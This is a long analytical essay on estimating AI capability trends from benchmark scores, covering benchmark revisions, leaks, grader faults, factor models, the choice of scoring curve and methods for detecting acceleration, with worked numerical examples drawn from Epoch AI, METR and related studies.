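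The ECI treats the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, so the correction does not look like a sudden gain in capability. However, this weakens the connection between the two periods. If an AI model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the score on the new version. This avoids counting shared test problems twice but discards the most direct evidence of how the versions differ.

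Suppose eight AI models have scores on both versions of a benchmark, and the differences between their two scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The average difference then has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the analyst instead estimates each version's constant from six scores by different AI models, and the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between the constants has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. A factor model could keep both scores for each AI model if it allowed their errors to be correlated. Running older AI models on the new version would also help by extending its scores further back in time.

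### Leaks, targeted training, budgets and graders

A benchmark's answers can become public without anyone cheating. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so AI models could not have memorised the solutions. In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, including solutions to many of these problems. AI models trained after that may reproduce a published proof, so a high score in 2027 will be weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same score would have been in September 2026.

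A developer can also have access to a benchmark's private questions. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions. Comparing an AI model's scores on the 50 withheld questions and the other 250 would be a useful check, but if the model scores around 50%, the difference would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

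Training aimed at a test's format is harder to document, because developers seldom say in detail what they trained on. But format clearly affects scores. On GPQA Diamond, for example, formatting failures lowered some AI models' scores by about ten points, to below the guessing level, and a little training on the answer format could have recovered those points.

Testers also change how they run a benchmark. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget (the amount of text an AI model may process while working on a problem) tenfold, because AI models increasingly exceeded the old limit. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing AI models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In a panel arranged by release date, the change therefore starts at the release of the oldest rerun model, months before November 2025. It also exaggerates the difference between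 strong and weak AI models, since mainly the strong ones got the larger budget.

The same changelog records a fault in the grader, the program that checks answers. In January 2026, Epoch fixed the fault for one Tier 4 problem and regraded the old solutions. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, so each gained 2.1 percentage points. The other models had not solved it, so their scores did not change. A grader that rejects correct answers therefore lowers the scores of the strongest models the most and makes progress look slower.

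Some faults affect only one result. When Epoch ran Grok 4 on Tier 4, technical errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and most interrupted problems count as wrong, so the recorded score of 2% may be too low. These errors do not change how the benchmark relates to the capability of later AI models.

### How the breaks enter the equations

The next table shows how several of these changes affect a benchmark that starts with a constant of −60 and a loading of 0.8. The last two columns give the expected scores when the common factor is 150 and 160.

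| Condition | Constant | Loading | Score at 150 | Score at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault or change | −60 | 0.8 | 60% | 68% |
| 43% of the questions are faulty | −34.2 | 0.456 | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Answers to 10% of the questions leak | −44 | 0.72 | 64% | 71.2% |
| A new scaffold adds 5 points for every AI model | −55 | 0.8 | 65% | 73% |
| A larger budget helps AI models more the further they are above 150 | −75 | 0.9 | 60% | 69% |

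Of these changes, only the scaffold affects the constant without also affecting the loading. A leak raises the constant because every AI model now gets the leaked questions right, and it lowers the loading because only the other 90% of questions still measure capability. Correcting faulty questions nearly doubles the loading, so the gap between the original and corrected versions widens from 25.8 points at a capability of 150 to 29.2 points at 160.

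The effect of training aimed at a benchmark usually builds up over several releases, so it is more like a random walk in the idiosyncratic component than a single step. But the random walk in the equations is as likely to go down as up, and this kind of training nearly always raises scores. If the model doesn't include an upward drift in the idiosyncratic component, some of the increase ends up in the common trend.

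### When averaging removes a break

Suppose that eight benchmarks like this one are scored each month and weighted equally. If a new scaffold raises the score on one of them by 5 points, the trend estimate from that benchmark rises by 6.25 units and the average of the eight rises by 0.8. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 units a year, so a single small break does little harm. But if the analyst joins the two versions of FrontierMath into one series, the estimate from that benchmark jumps by 32 units and the average by 4, or three and a half months of progress.

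Breaks on several benchmarks partly cancel if they are unrelated and equally likely to raise or lower scores. If all eight readings shift by 6.25 units in random directions, the average typically moves by only 2.2 units. But leaks, better scaffolds, larger budgets and corrected questions mostly raise scores. If such a change adds 5 points to each benchmark once every two years, at unrelated times, the estimated trend rises by about 3 extra units a year. A larger panel would make this false growth steadier without reducing it. A constant bias would mostly not affect comparisons of growth between years, but if the breaks became more frequent, the trend would seem to accelerate.

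The worst case is a change that affects many benchmarks at once. For example, developers can train AI models on huge numbers of mathematics and programming tasks because computers can check many of the answers automatically. If this training adds 4 points to six of the eight benchmarks and nothing to the other two, the estimated factor rises by 3.75 units, more than three months of progress. A true rise of that size would have added 3 points to every benchmark, so six benchmarks are 1 point higher than expected and two are 3 points lower. Measurement errors of 3 points would hide these differences.

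An improvement in mathematics is real progress in that field, but it should not be treated as an equal gain on every kind of task. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show that the two can diverge. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a value of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167. Ho and colleagues consider similar differences on individual benchmarks weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. If a panel consists mostly of mathematics and coding benchmarks, we cannot use it to distinguish a general advance from a gain in those two fields.

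### What econometricians know about unstable loadings

Economists have the same problem when a new policy or a crisis changes how individual series respond to the economy. According to Doz and Fuleky, Stock and Watson proved in 2002 that principal components still recover the factors if the loadings drift slowly and the drifts of different series are only weakly related. Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability*, showed that the factors can still be recovered under larger changes in the loadings than earlier theory had suggested. In their simulations, unstable loadings had a limited effect on the estimated factors and a larger one on the estimated number of factors.

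Real data support this. In a 2009 study of 110 US series from 1959 to 2006, Stock and Watson found unstable loadings in about half of the series after 1984, but the full sample still gave good estimates of the factors. They got the best forecasts by estimating the factors from the whole sample and the forecasting equation only from the period when its coefficients were stable. An analyst could similarly estimate the AI capability trend from all years but forecast FrontierMath scores using only the new version's constant and loading.

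Large breaks shared by many series have a different effect, which Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, derived from the covariances between the series. With a single factor, the part of the covariance matrix that comes from the factor is

*V* (*s* *λλ*′ + (1 − *s*) *μμ*′)

Here *V* is the variance of the factor, *s* is the share of the sample before the break, and *λ* and *μ* are the lists of loadings before and after it. If *λ* and *μ* are not proportional, this matrix has the same structure as one produced by two factors. In general, *k* breaks make *r* factors look like (*k* + 1)*r* factors.

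Suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 8 and 2, so their scores move in a ratio of 4 to 1. If the second loading rises to 6, the ratio becomes 4 to 3. No single pair of constant loadings fits both periods, so the data seem to contain a second factor. But if the loadings instead rise to 16 and 4, the ratio is still 4 to 1. One factor then fits the whole sample, and it seems to move twice as fast after the change. We cannot distinguish this from a real acceleration using the scores alone.

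Adding factors is enough if the goal is only to split each series into a common and an idiosyncratic part. Breitung and Eickmeier point out that the model has to include the break to recover the original factor. Estimating the AI trend requires the original factor, so an unexplained second factor that appears partway through the sample should prompt a search for changes in the benchmarks.

The available tests for breaks would work poorly on a benchmark panel. Doz and Fuleky describe one that performs well with at least 100 periods, but Epoch's data cover only 44 months. When applied to Stock and Watson's data, the test dated the break to around 1979 or 1980 instead of 1984. Even after a huge event, it can be unclear whether loadings changed. In a 2012 study of 132 series, Stock and Watson concluded that the financial crisis consisted of unusually large shocks to the existing factors, with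 few changes in loadings. Cheng and colleagues later found strong evidence in the same dataset for changed loadings and a new factor.

These results also concern stationary data, where a higher loading makes a series swing more widely in both directions. The AI trend keeps rising, so the effect of a changed loading keeps growing. If a benchmark's loading rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when the trend is at 150, as in the last row of the table, but the model keeps using the old values, scores will be 1 point higher than expected when the trend reaches 160 and 2 points higher at 170. The proofs that small breaks are harmless are therefore less reassuring here than in macroeconomics.

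### Benchmarks built for the AI models of their day

Designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current AI models mostly fail. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, each of the six AI models tested solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Digital Applied. For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A new benchmark's difficulty and release date therefore both depend on the trend that an analyst wants to estimate.

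Designers may make harder benchmarks as capability rises, but this need not bias a factor model, because the model does not assume that difficulty is unrelated to capability. It estimates each benchmark's constant from AI models or months that also have scores on other benchmarks. If designers react only to scores already in the panel, introducing a harder benchmark is as harmless as retiring a saturated one.

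This defence can fail in three ways, however. One involves the assumptions that keep estimates stable when data are scarce. Suppose an analyst assumes that benchmarks have similar difficulties, and this pulls each estimate a tenth of the way towards the average. If the average is 140 and a new benchmark's true difficulty is 170, its estimated difficulty is 167. AI models with scores only on this benchmark then seem 3 units less capable than they are, and growth looks too slow. Epoch largely avoids this by making only weak assumptions about difficulty. An analyst who needs stronger assumptions could let expected difficulty rise with the date a benchmark was introduced, but that would build an assumption about progress into the estimate.

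A benchmark can also understate a current AI model's ability if its designers discard every question that the AI model answers correctly. Suppose the AI model has a 20% chance of answering each candidate question correctly, tries each one once, and only the questions it fails go into the benchmark. Its recorded score is 0%, although it would get about 20% on a second attempt. An equally capable AI model released a month later would also score about 20%, which would look like rapid progress. The remedy is to exclude the first AI model's filtering score or to run that AI model again on the finished benchmark.

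The most serious problem is how designers choose which subjects to test. SWE-bench Verified appeared a month before the first reasoning models, and FrontierMath two months after them. If designers increasingly test the kinds of task at which new AI models are improving fastest, the common factor shifts towards those tasks and the estimated trend steepens. Growth in 2026 would then not be comparable with growth in 2023, even if designers chose mathematics and code because people want AI to have these skills. One check is to fit the model only to benchmarks that existed before the supposed acceleration. Many of those are now saturated, so the check works best for the first year or so after the change.

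### Repairing the series

Changes to a benchmark are easier to correct for if each score is labeled with the benchmark's version, scaffold, budget and grader. The release date alone is not enough, because testers may have run two AI models released in the same month under different rules.

The cleanest way to handle a known revision is to split the series, as Epoch does with FrontierMath. But the average benchmark in the monthly panel has only about six scores, so a split would leave about three in each half to estimate a constant, a loading and an error variance. If the share of faulty questions is known, the analyst can instead assume that the old version's expected score is a fixed fraction of the new one's. This adds no parameters, but judging by the Tier 4 figures, the relation seems only approximate.

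A step dummy that switches on with the new rules needs only one parameter, the shift in the constant. This suits a scaffold that helps all AI models equally. It would be too simple for a revision like FrontierMath's, because the gap between the versions grows with capability. In the earlier table, a step that is correct at a capability of 150 is 3.4 points too small at 160.

When the date of a change is unknown, the benchmark's constant can follow its own random walk. The benchmark then loses influence as time passes since its last reliable comparison with the others. If its readings start with an error variance of 9 and the constant's shocks add 1 each month, the variance is 33 after two years, and the benchmark has about a quarter of its original weight. Drifting constants do not protect against shared changes, though. If training raises most scores together, one rise in the common factor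 is a much more likely explanation under the model than dozens of separate drifts.

Leaving out one benchmark at a time shows whether the trend depends on a single series. In the example with the joined FrontierMath series, the false gain of 4 units disappears when the analyst leaves out that series, and is 4.6 units when the analyst leaves out any other. But in the example with six affected benchmarks, every refit still shows a false gain of 3.6 to 4.3 units. It is therefore better to leave out whole groups as well, such as all mathematics benchmarks or all scores reported by developers. If the trend changes a lot, the analyst should publish both versions.

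Private test sets help prevent leaks, but developers can still train on similar tasks, and errors are harder to find because outsiders cannot check the questions. FrontierMath kept almost all of its problems private, and more than a year passed before Epoch learned how many were faulty. A sensible compromise is to give independent reviewers confidential access and replace some of the questions regularly. Running the same AI models on the old and new sets then provides scores that link the two.

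## What the common trend measures

Even if every benchmark kept the same questions, tools and grader for years, the common trend would be hard to interpret. It might combine several skills that improve at different rates, and a rise from 140 to 150 might not be as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160.

### Counting factors with eigenvalues

Analysts usually estimate the number of common factors in a panel from the changes in each series. They rescale each series' changes to a variance of 1 and compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one principal component. If the changes in ten series are uncorrelated, all ten eigenvalues are close to 1 in a long sample. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5 each, which suggests a single factor.

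In a short sample, chance correlations also produce some large eigenvalues. A widely used criterion by Bai and Ng, which *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* applies in its simulations, therefore penalises each additional factor. It selects the number of factors *r* that minimises

ln(unexplained share of the variance) + *r* × (*N* + *T*)/(*NT*) × ln(min(*N*, *T*))

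where *N* is the number of series and *T* the number of periods. For 59 complete series and 43 monthly changes, the penalty is 0.15 per factor, so each new factor has to explain at least 14% of the variance that the others leave unexplained. With only eight series, it has to explain at least 27%. A weak second factor could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark panel, even without the gaps.

These eigenvalues give the total number of common factors, whether their shocks last or fade. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) separates non-stationary common factors from stationary ones, and only the non-stationary ones are trends. Barigozzi and Luciani's US panel, for example, had six factors but only one common trend.

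The method can also miss a trend, because computing correlations removes steady growth. If capability rose in a straight line, only noise would remain, and the eigenvalues would show no common factor.

### Why rising series look one-dimensional

Levels can instead overstate how much benchmarks have in common. Suppose two benchmarks each gain 1 point a month for unrelated reasons, with independent measurement errors of 3 points. Over 44 months, their scores have a correlation of about 0.95. In a panel of ten such benchmarks, a single component accounts for 95% of the variance, although the benchmarks share only an upward trend and their monthly changes are uncorrelated.

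Unrelated random walks without steady growth tend to produce several false factors instead of one. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* simulated 100 independent series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. With 100 periods, the first three components accounted for 38% of the variance, and the criterion always selected at least two factors. Longer samples made the error worse. When applied to one-period-ahead forecast errors instead of levels, the criterion correctly selected no factors in every sample.

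*Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) shows mathematically why this happens. The eigenvalues of independent random walks fall roughly with the square of their rank, so the first few are much larger than the rest. Intuitively, a random walk moves mostly in long, slow swings, so a few smooth shapes can describe most such paths over a limited period.

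Analyzing the series in levels can give the right answer. In another simulation, half of the series shared one trend, and the criterion found exactly one factor. But a single large component in the levels of AI benchmarks could come from a shared ability or merely from scores rising at the same time.

### How many dimensions AI benchmarks have

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions, as Krakauer does, that sparse data spanning many years raise such correlations.

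In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in benchmark scores. He analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second accounted for only slightly more variance than expected from random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and other agentic tasks (tasks that require a series of actions), and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

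The second component looks more like a lasting difference between developers than a second trend. For example, GPT-5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o are both among the five lowest on it, although they came out a year apart. The analysis may understate the number of dimensions, because filling in missing scores from similar AI models makes the scores more alike. The random data contained no growth over time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the first component comes from growth alone.

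Burnham describes two possible reasons for a dominant component. One underlying ability may improve performance on all tasks, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but Burnham considers the second component slight evidence for separate abilities. This matters for forecasts because, if the abilities are separate, scores could stop following a common trend as soon as developers stopped investing in some of those abilities.

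The residuals in the study by Ho and colleagues show a similar pattern. A single capability value per AI model predicted scores well, with an average *R*² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. It did not account for some strengths and weaknesses, including those of Claude and Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench.

The four-axis Bayesian index of 2026 has separate axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering benchmarks, and it predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does. But its data include human test-takers, who usually find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so some of the improvement probably comes from differences between humans and AI. The axis for older benchmarks may also reflect when testers used those benchmarks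 as much as a distinct skill.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed a much more complete dataset, with 4,395 AI models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. In a linear factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. This factor increased with the number of parameters, the usual measure of an AI model's size, and Kearns interpreted it as a proxy for size. After Kearns applied a logit transform adjusted for guessing and let size influence the factors directly, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

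Kearns says the dominant factor disappeared because the model included size. But a version with the transform and without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve relating ability to score seems to have mattered more than size. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst chooses. The new model predicted 12 of the 19 held-out tasks better than the main alternative did, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

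All three factors increased with model size. If developers keep building larger AI models, the factors will tend to rise together, so a panel could easily contain three factors but only one trend. One common trend is a reasonable starting point, but none of these analyses tests whether the smaller dimensions have lasting trends of their own.

### When coding races ahead

Suppose that coding ability grows by 20 points a year and all other skills by 8. If eight equally precise benchmarks have scores each month, a model with one trend roughly averages the growth on those benchmarks:

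| Coding benchmarks among the eight | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points |
| 4 | 14 points |
| 6 | 17 points |

An estimate of 14 points is too low for coding and too high for everything else. If testers gradually replace other benchmarks with coding ones, estimated growth rises from 11 to 17 points even though neither kind of skill is improving any faster. New benchmarks cause no jump when they enter the panel, so the false acceleration is hard to notice.

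Scores on existing coding benchmarks move further and further above their expected values, while scores on the other benchmarks fall further below theirs. These growing residuals are a warning sign, but if every benchmark has its own random walk, the random walks absorb them and they don't appear in the chart of the common trend.

A second trend would solve the problem in principle, but the analyst would have to decide what the two trends represent, because a general trend plus a coding trend can fit the scores exactly as well as a coding trend plus a trend for everything else. With about eight scores a month, it is more practical to keep one trend in the model and refit the model separately to coding benchmarks and to all others.

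### How the curve sets the units

Even if all skills improved together, the size of a unit would depend on the link function. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues this in detail. Measuring growth requires an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, as they do in degrees Celsius. The essay argues that the ECI's intervals come from its assumed logistic curve.

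The next table shows how much capability growth the same scores on one benchmark imply under different curves. For each curve, the gain from 27% to 50% counts as one unit. The asymmetric curve is the complementary log-log curve, which approaches 100% faster than the logistic curve.

| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Asymmetric curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
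| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

If each gain took a year, progress would be almost steady on the logistic scale and would slow by more than half on the other two. All three curves rank the AI models in the same order. The differences between the curves shrink when other benchmarks are in their middle range, but no curve clearly fits the scores best. Ho and colleagues found that the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about equally well in cross-validation, with *R*² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

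The essay treats the choice of one shared curve as a relatively minor problem because ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own ranks. Replacing the values with ranks discards all information about intervals, yet the overall picture hardly changes. This is reassuring about the broad rise in capability but not about acceleration, because a path whose growth triples halfway through also has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line.

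### Curves that differ between benchmarks

The essay's more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. If capability rises from 130 to 140, 150 and 160 in successive years, doubling every interval above 145 changes the values to 130, 140, 155 and 175. The yearly gains then change from 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 15 and 20.

The new values can predict the same scores if the benchmarks' curves change too. A benchmark that measures only AI models below 145 keeps its curve, and one that measures only those above 145 has its slope halved. Only a benchmark that covers both sides has to change shape, becoming flatter above 145 than below. Steady and accelerating progress therefore differ only in the curve shapes they imply for benchmarks that cover both sides, and noisy scores on a few such benchmarks can hardly distinguish the two.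 If every benchmark could have any rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the AI models.

The essay gives some evidence that the benchmarks have changed. In the ECI fit, those from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which recent AI models are especially good at. The author acknowledges that this is inconclusive. The new benchmarks may really separate AI models more sharply, in which case the ECI handles them correctly. Slopes are also hard to estimate for older benchmarks where most scores are near the ceiling.

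The intervals do not always match people's impressions either. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people were more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early estimates may be unreliable, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable. The essay's explanation is that the intervals simply result from the modelling assumptions.

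Changing to a scale on which past growth was steady would not solve the problem, because that choice of scale rules out any past acceleration.

### Capability and time horizon

METR's time horizon seems to avoid this problem, because minutes are equal units with a true zero. Ho and colleagues related the horizon to their capability value *C* and found

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The relation was fitted to about 60% of the AI models with both measurements, and the others were used for validation. The relation had an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from individual benchmarks.

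The estimated frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. The next table starts from GPT-4's value of 1.60 and shows the horizons this steady growth implies.

| Year | *C* | Horizon | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

As *C* grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 each year, which is a doubling about every four months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart in *C* and are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points if the relation still holds.

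Equal increases in the time horizon need not be equal gains in capability. According to the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be larger than all progress in AI before Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, since a task well beyond someone's skill can take that person many times longer. If so, the logarithm of the horizon measures ability better than the horizon itself.

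That logarithm is not necessarily an interval scale either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. For other purposes, the horizon itself may be the better measure. An employer who pays by the hour may care more about the length of tasks an AI model can complete than about an abstract ability.

### What survives a change of scale

A rescaling that preserves order can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, but a more capable AI model always keeps a higher value. Conclusions about the trend differ in how much structure they need:

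| Conclusion | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|
| One AI model is more capable than another | Order |
| The frontier has stopped rising | Order |
| A developer has matched the frontier of nine months ago | Order, plus release dates |
| Progress has accelerated, or was twice as fast as last year | Equal units |
| One AI model is twice as capable as another | Equal units and a true zero |

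Delays measured in months are especially useful because their units are meaningful on any capability scale. Changing the scale also doesn't affect the probability that one AI model is more capable than another, or where a median capability estimate ranks relative to other AI models. It can, however, change where an average of several estimates ranks.

A sudden jump is more robust to rescaling than a gradual acceleration. If one month's gain is ten times as large as the gains just before and after it, a smooth rescaling stretches all of them by similar factors, so the jump remains visible. But a smooth rescaling can completely remove a gradual acceleration over several years. An abrupt change in slope usually remains visible, unless the scale has a kink at that level of capability. Such a kink is most likely where one set of benchmarks replaces another.

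According to the essay, not all scales are equally plausible. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another, which rules out absurd choices such as raising the ECI to the 250th power. But these comparisons are too imprecise to establish that progress in one year was 50% faster than in the year before.

### Prediction as a test of the scale

A fixed scale can still be useful if it predicts new results. Epoch AI converts ECI values back into expected scores on individual benchmarks. On WeirdML, for example, the expected score is 59% at an ECI of 150 and 76% at 160. A change in ECI therefore implies a change in expected scores, whether or not a point always represents the same amount of capability.

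Predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show that the units are right, because a rescaled index makes the same predictions if the curves linking it to benchmark scores are adjusted to match. Forecasts over time are a better test. In the time-horizon table, extending the gain from year 1 to year 2 in a straight line gives a year 3 horizon of 28 hours if the line is drawn in *C*, but about 7 hours if it is drawn in minutes. Later results can show which scale makes the straight-line forecast more accurate.

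Forecast accuracy can also help an analyst choose the link function. Chess ratings originally used a normal curve and later switched to a logistic one, because weaker players beat much stronger ones more often than the normal curve implied. AI benchmarks provide less evidence of this kind, because scores near the floor and ceiling are unreliable. An analyst can still fit the trend with several curves, record the forecasts and compare them with scores from later releases. If one curve repeatedly gives the best forecasts, that is a good reason to forecast with it, though the units of its scale may still not represent equal amounts of capability.

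## What simulations and capability data show

Researchers can test whether a method detects a true acceleration by applying it to simulated benchmark scores, for which they choose when capability speeds up and by how much. Real scores don't allow this test because nobody observes capability directly.

### Artificial accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method this way. With the example settings from their appendix, they proceeded as follows:

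1. Spread the releases of 600 AI models at random over the years 2020 to 2030.
2. Let capability rise along a straight line, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05 units. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the line becomes two or more times as steep.
3. Let the difficulty of 30 benchmarks rise along a straight line too, but at the original rate throughout.
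4. Test each AI model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, calculate its scores with the logistic curve and keep those between 5% and 95%.

They then treated these scores like real ones. They estimated each AI model's capability, selected the frontier models and fitted a line with one bend, whose date they also estimated. They counted the bend as an acceleration if the slope after it was more than a certain multiple of the slope before it.

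With moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all AI models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which they found surprising. One possible reason is that rapidly improving models soon score above 95% on benchmarks whose difficulty has not accelerated, so those scores drop out of the data.

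Under these settings, the method could plausibly detect an acceleration within three months. If the growth rate doubles from its normal 0.55 units a year, new AI models will be 0.14 units above the old trend line after three months, almost three times the noise. About 15 models come out in that time. The published equation includes the noise term only before the acceleration. This may be a notation error, but if the simulation also left out noise after that point, accelerations were easier to detect.

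The method's main weakness is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady growth, their method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the prior probability of an acceleration is 10% and the method detects every real one, an alarm raises that probability to only 23% with a false-alarm rate of 38%, and to 44% with a rate of 14%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

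Real data are harder than these simulations. Testers do not choose benchmarks at random, and benchmarks change. The noise may also have heavier tails than the simulated noise; three of four tests on the real residuals found a departure from a normal distribution. The most important difference is that the simulated trend has no shocks. In the simulations, capability scatters around a straight line, so a run of strong releases is either luck or a change in slope. If real capability follows something closer to a random walk, such runs will be more common, and a method that looks for changes in slope will report more of them.

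A joint state-space model estimates capability and its path over time in one step. It could reduce false alarms because it gives less weight to AI models with few scores and allows for ordinary variation in growth, so a few strong releases need not count as a new trend. However, allowing for this variation also slows detection of a real change. Suppose growth doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, which adds 1.17 points a month, and the analyst knows capability exactly. If the trend's monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the extra growth takes three months to reach twice the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes a year.

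Nobody has run a joint model on these simulated data, so it is unknown whether it would do better overall. A fair comparison would need equal false-alarm rates, since any method can detect accelerations sooner by raising more alarms.

### The bend in April 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data from 2023 onwards, it placed a bend in the trend at April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points on the ECI's scale. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration. That rule is strict, because a true doubling would produce an estimated ratio below 2 about half the time.

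Epoch AI later repeated the estimate with ECI values for AI models released up to December 2025. Growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, with the breakpoint again in April 2024. METR's time horizon accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

Reasoning models could have caused the bend in the ECI, even though the first ones came out in September 2024, five months after it. A line with a bend cannot jump, so if capability jumps and then grows faster, the fitted line has to start climbing faster before the jump to reach the right height afterwards. The smoother treats a jump in much the same way. We can estimate the size of this effect from the separate trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher than the other and rose 7.8 points a year faster.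 Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, so an estimated bend in April is compatible with a jump in September.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight descriptions of progress:

| Curve | Path of capability |
|---|---|
| Linear | Constant growth |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the data favour it |
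| Log-augmented linear | Growth that speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | Growth that speeds up steadily |
| Power law | Growth that speeds up at an estimated power of time |
| Exponential | Growth in proportion to an expanding quantity |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Only the reasoning split allows a sudden jump. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, forecast the later values, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their forecast error over the following six months.

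| Measure | Training data for the first forecast end in | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Reasoning split |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | January 2024 | Reasoning split |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Reasoning split |
| Index from WeirdML's second version | January 2025 | Linear |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the best one, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

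The index from WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this benchmark may test different skills, because AI models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected. The other three measures focus on mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to other fields.

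Testing forecasts on later data is a good way to compare curves, but these forecasts used hindsight in two ways. Nobody in June 2024 could have known that reasoning models would need a separate line. The ECI values also came from a fit to the whole dataset, so the value for an AI model from early 2024 already reflected later test results. The first problem certainly favoured the reasoning split, and the second probably did to some extent.

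### How much depends on GPT-4

The separate lines from September 2026 rise 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted the first line to ten models and the second to 13, each the best of its type at release. Epoch published the values, so we can check how much these rates depend on the first model in each group. The table gives the original fits and new ones without that model.

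| AI models in the fit | Growth per year | Height of the line on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, all ten | 6.4 | 132.6 |
| Non-reasoning, without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 132.4 |
| Reasoning, all 13 | 14.2 | 137.3 |
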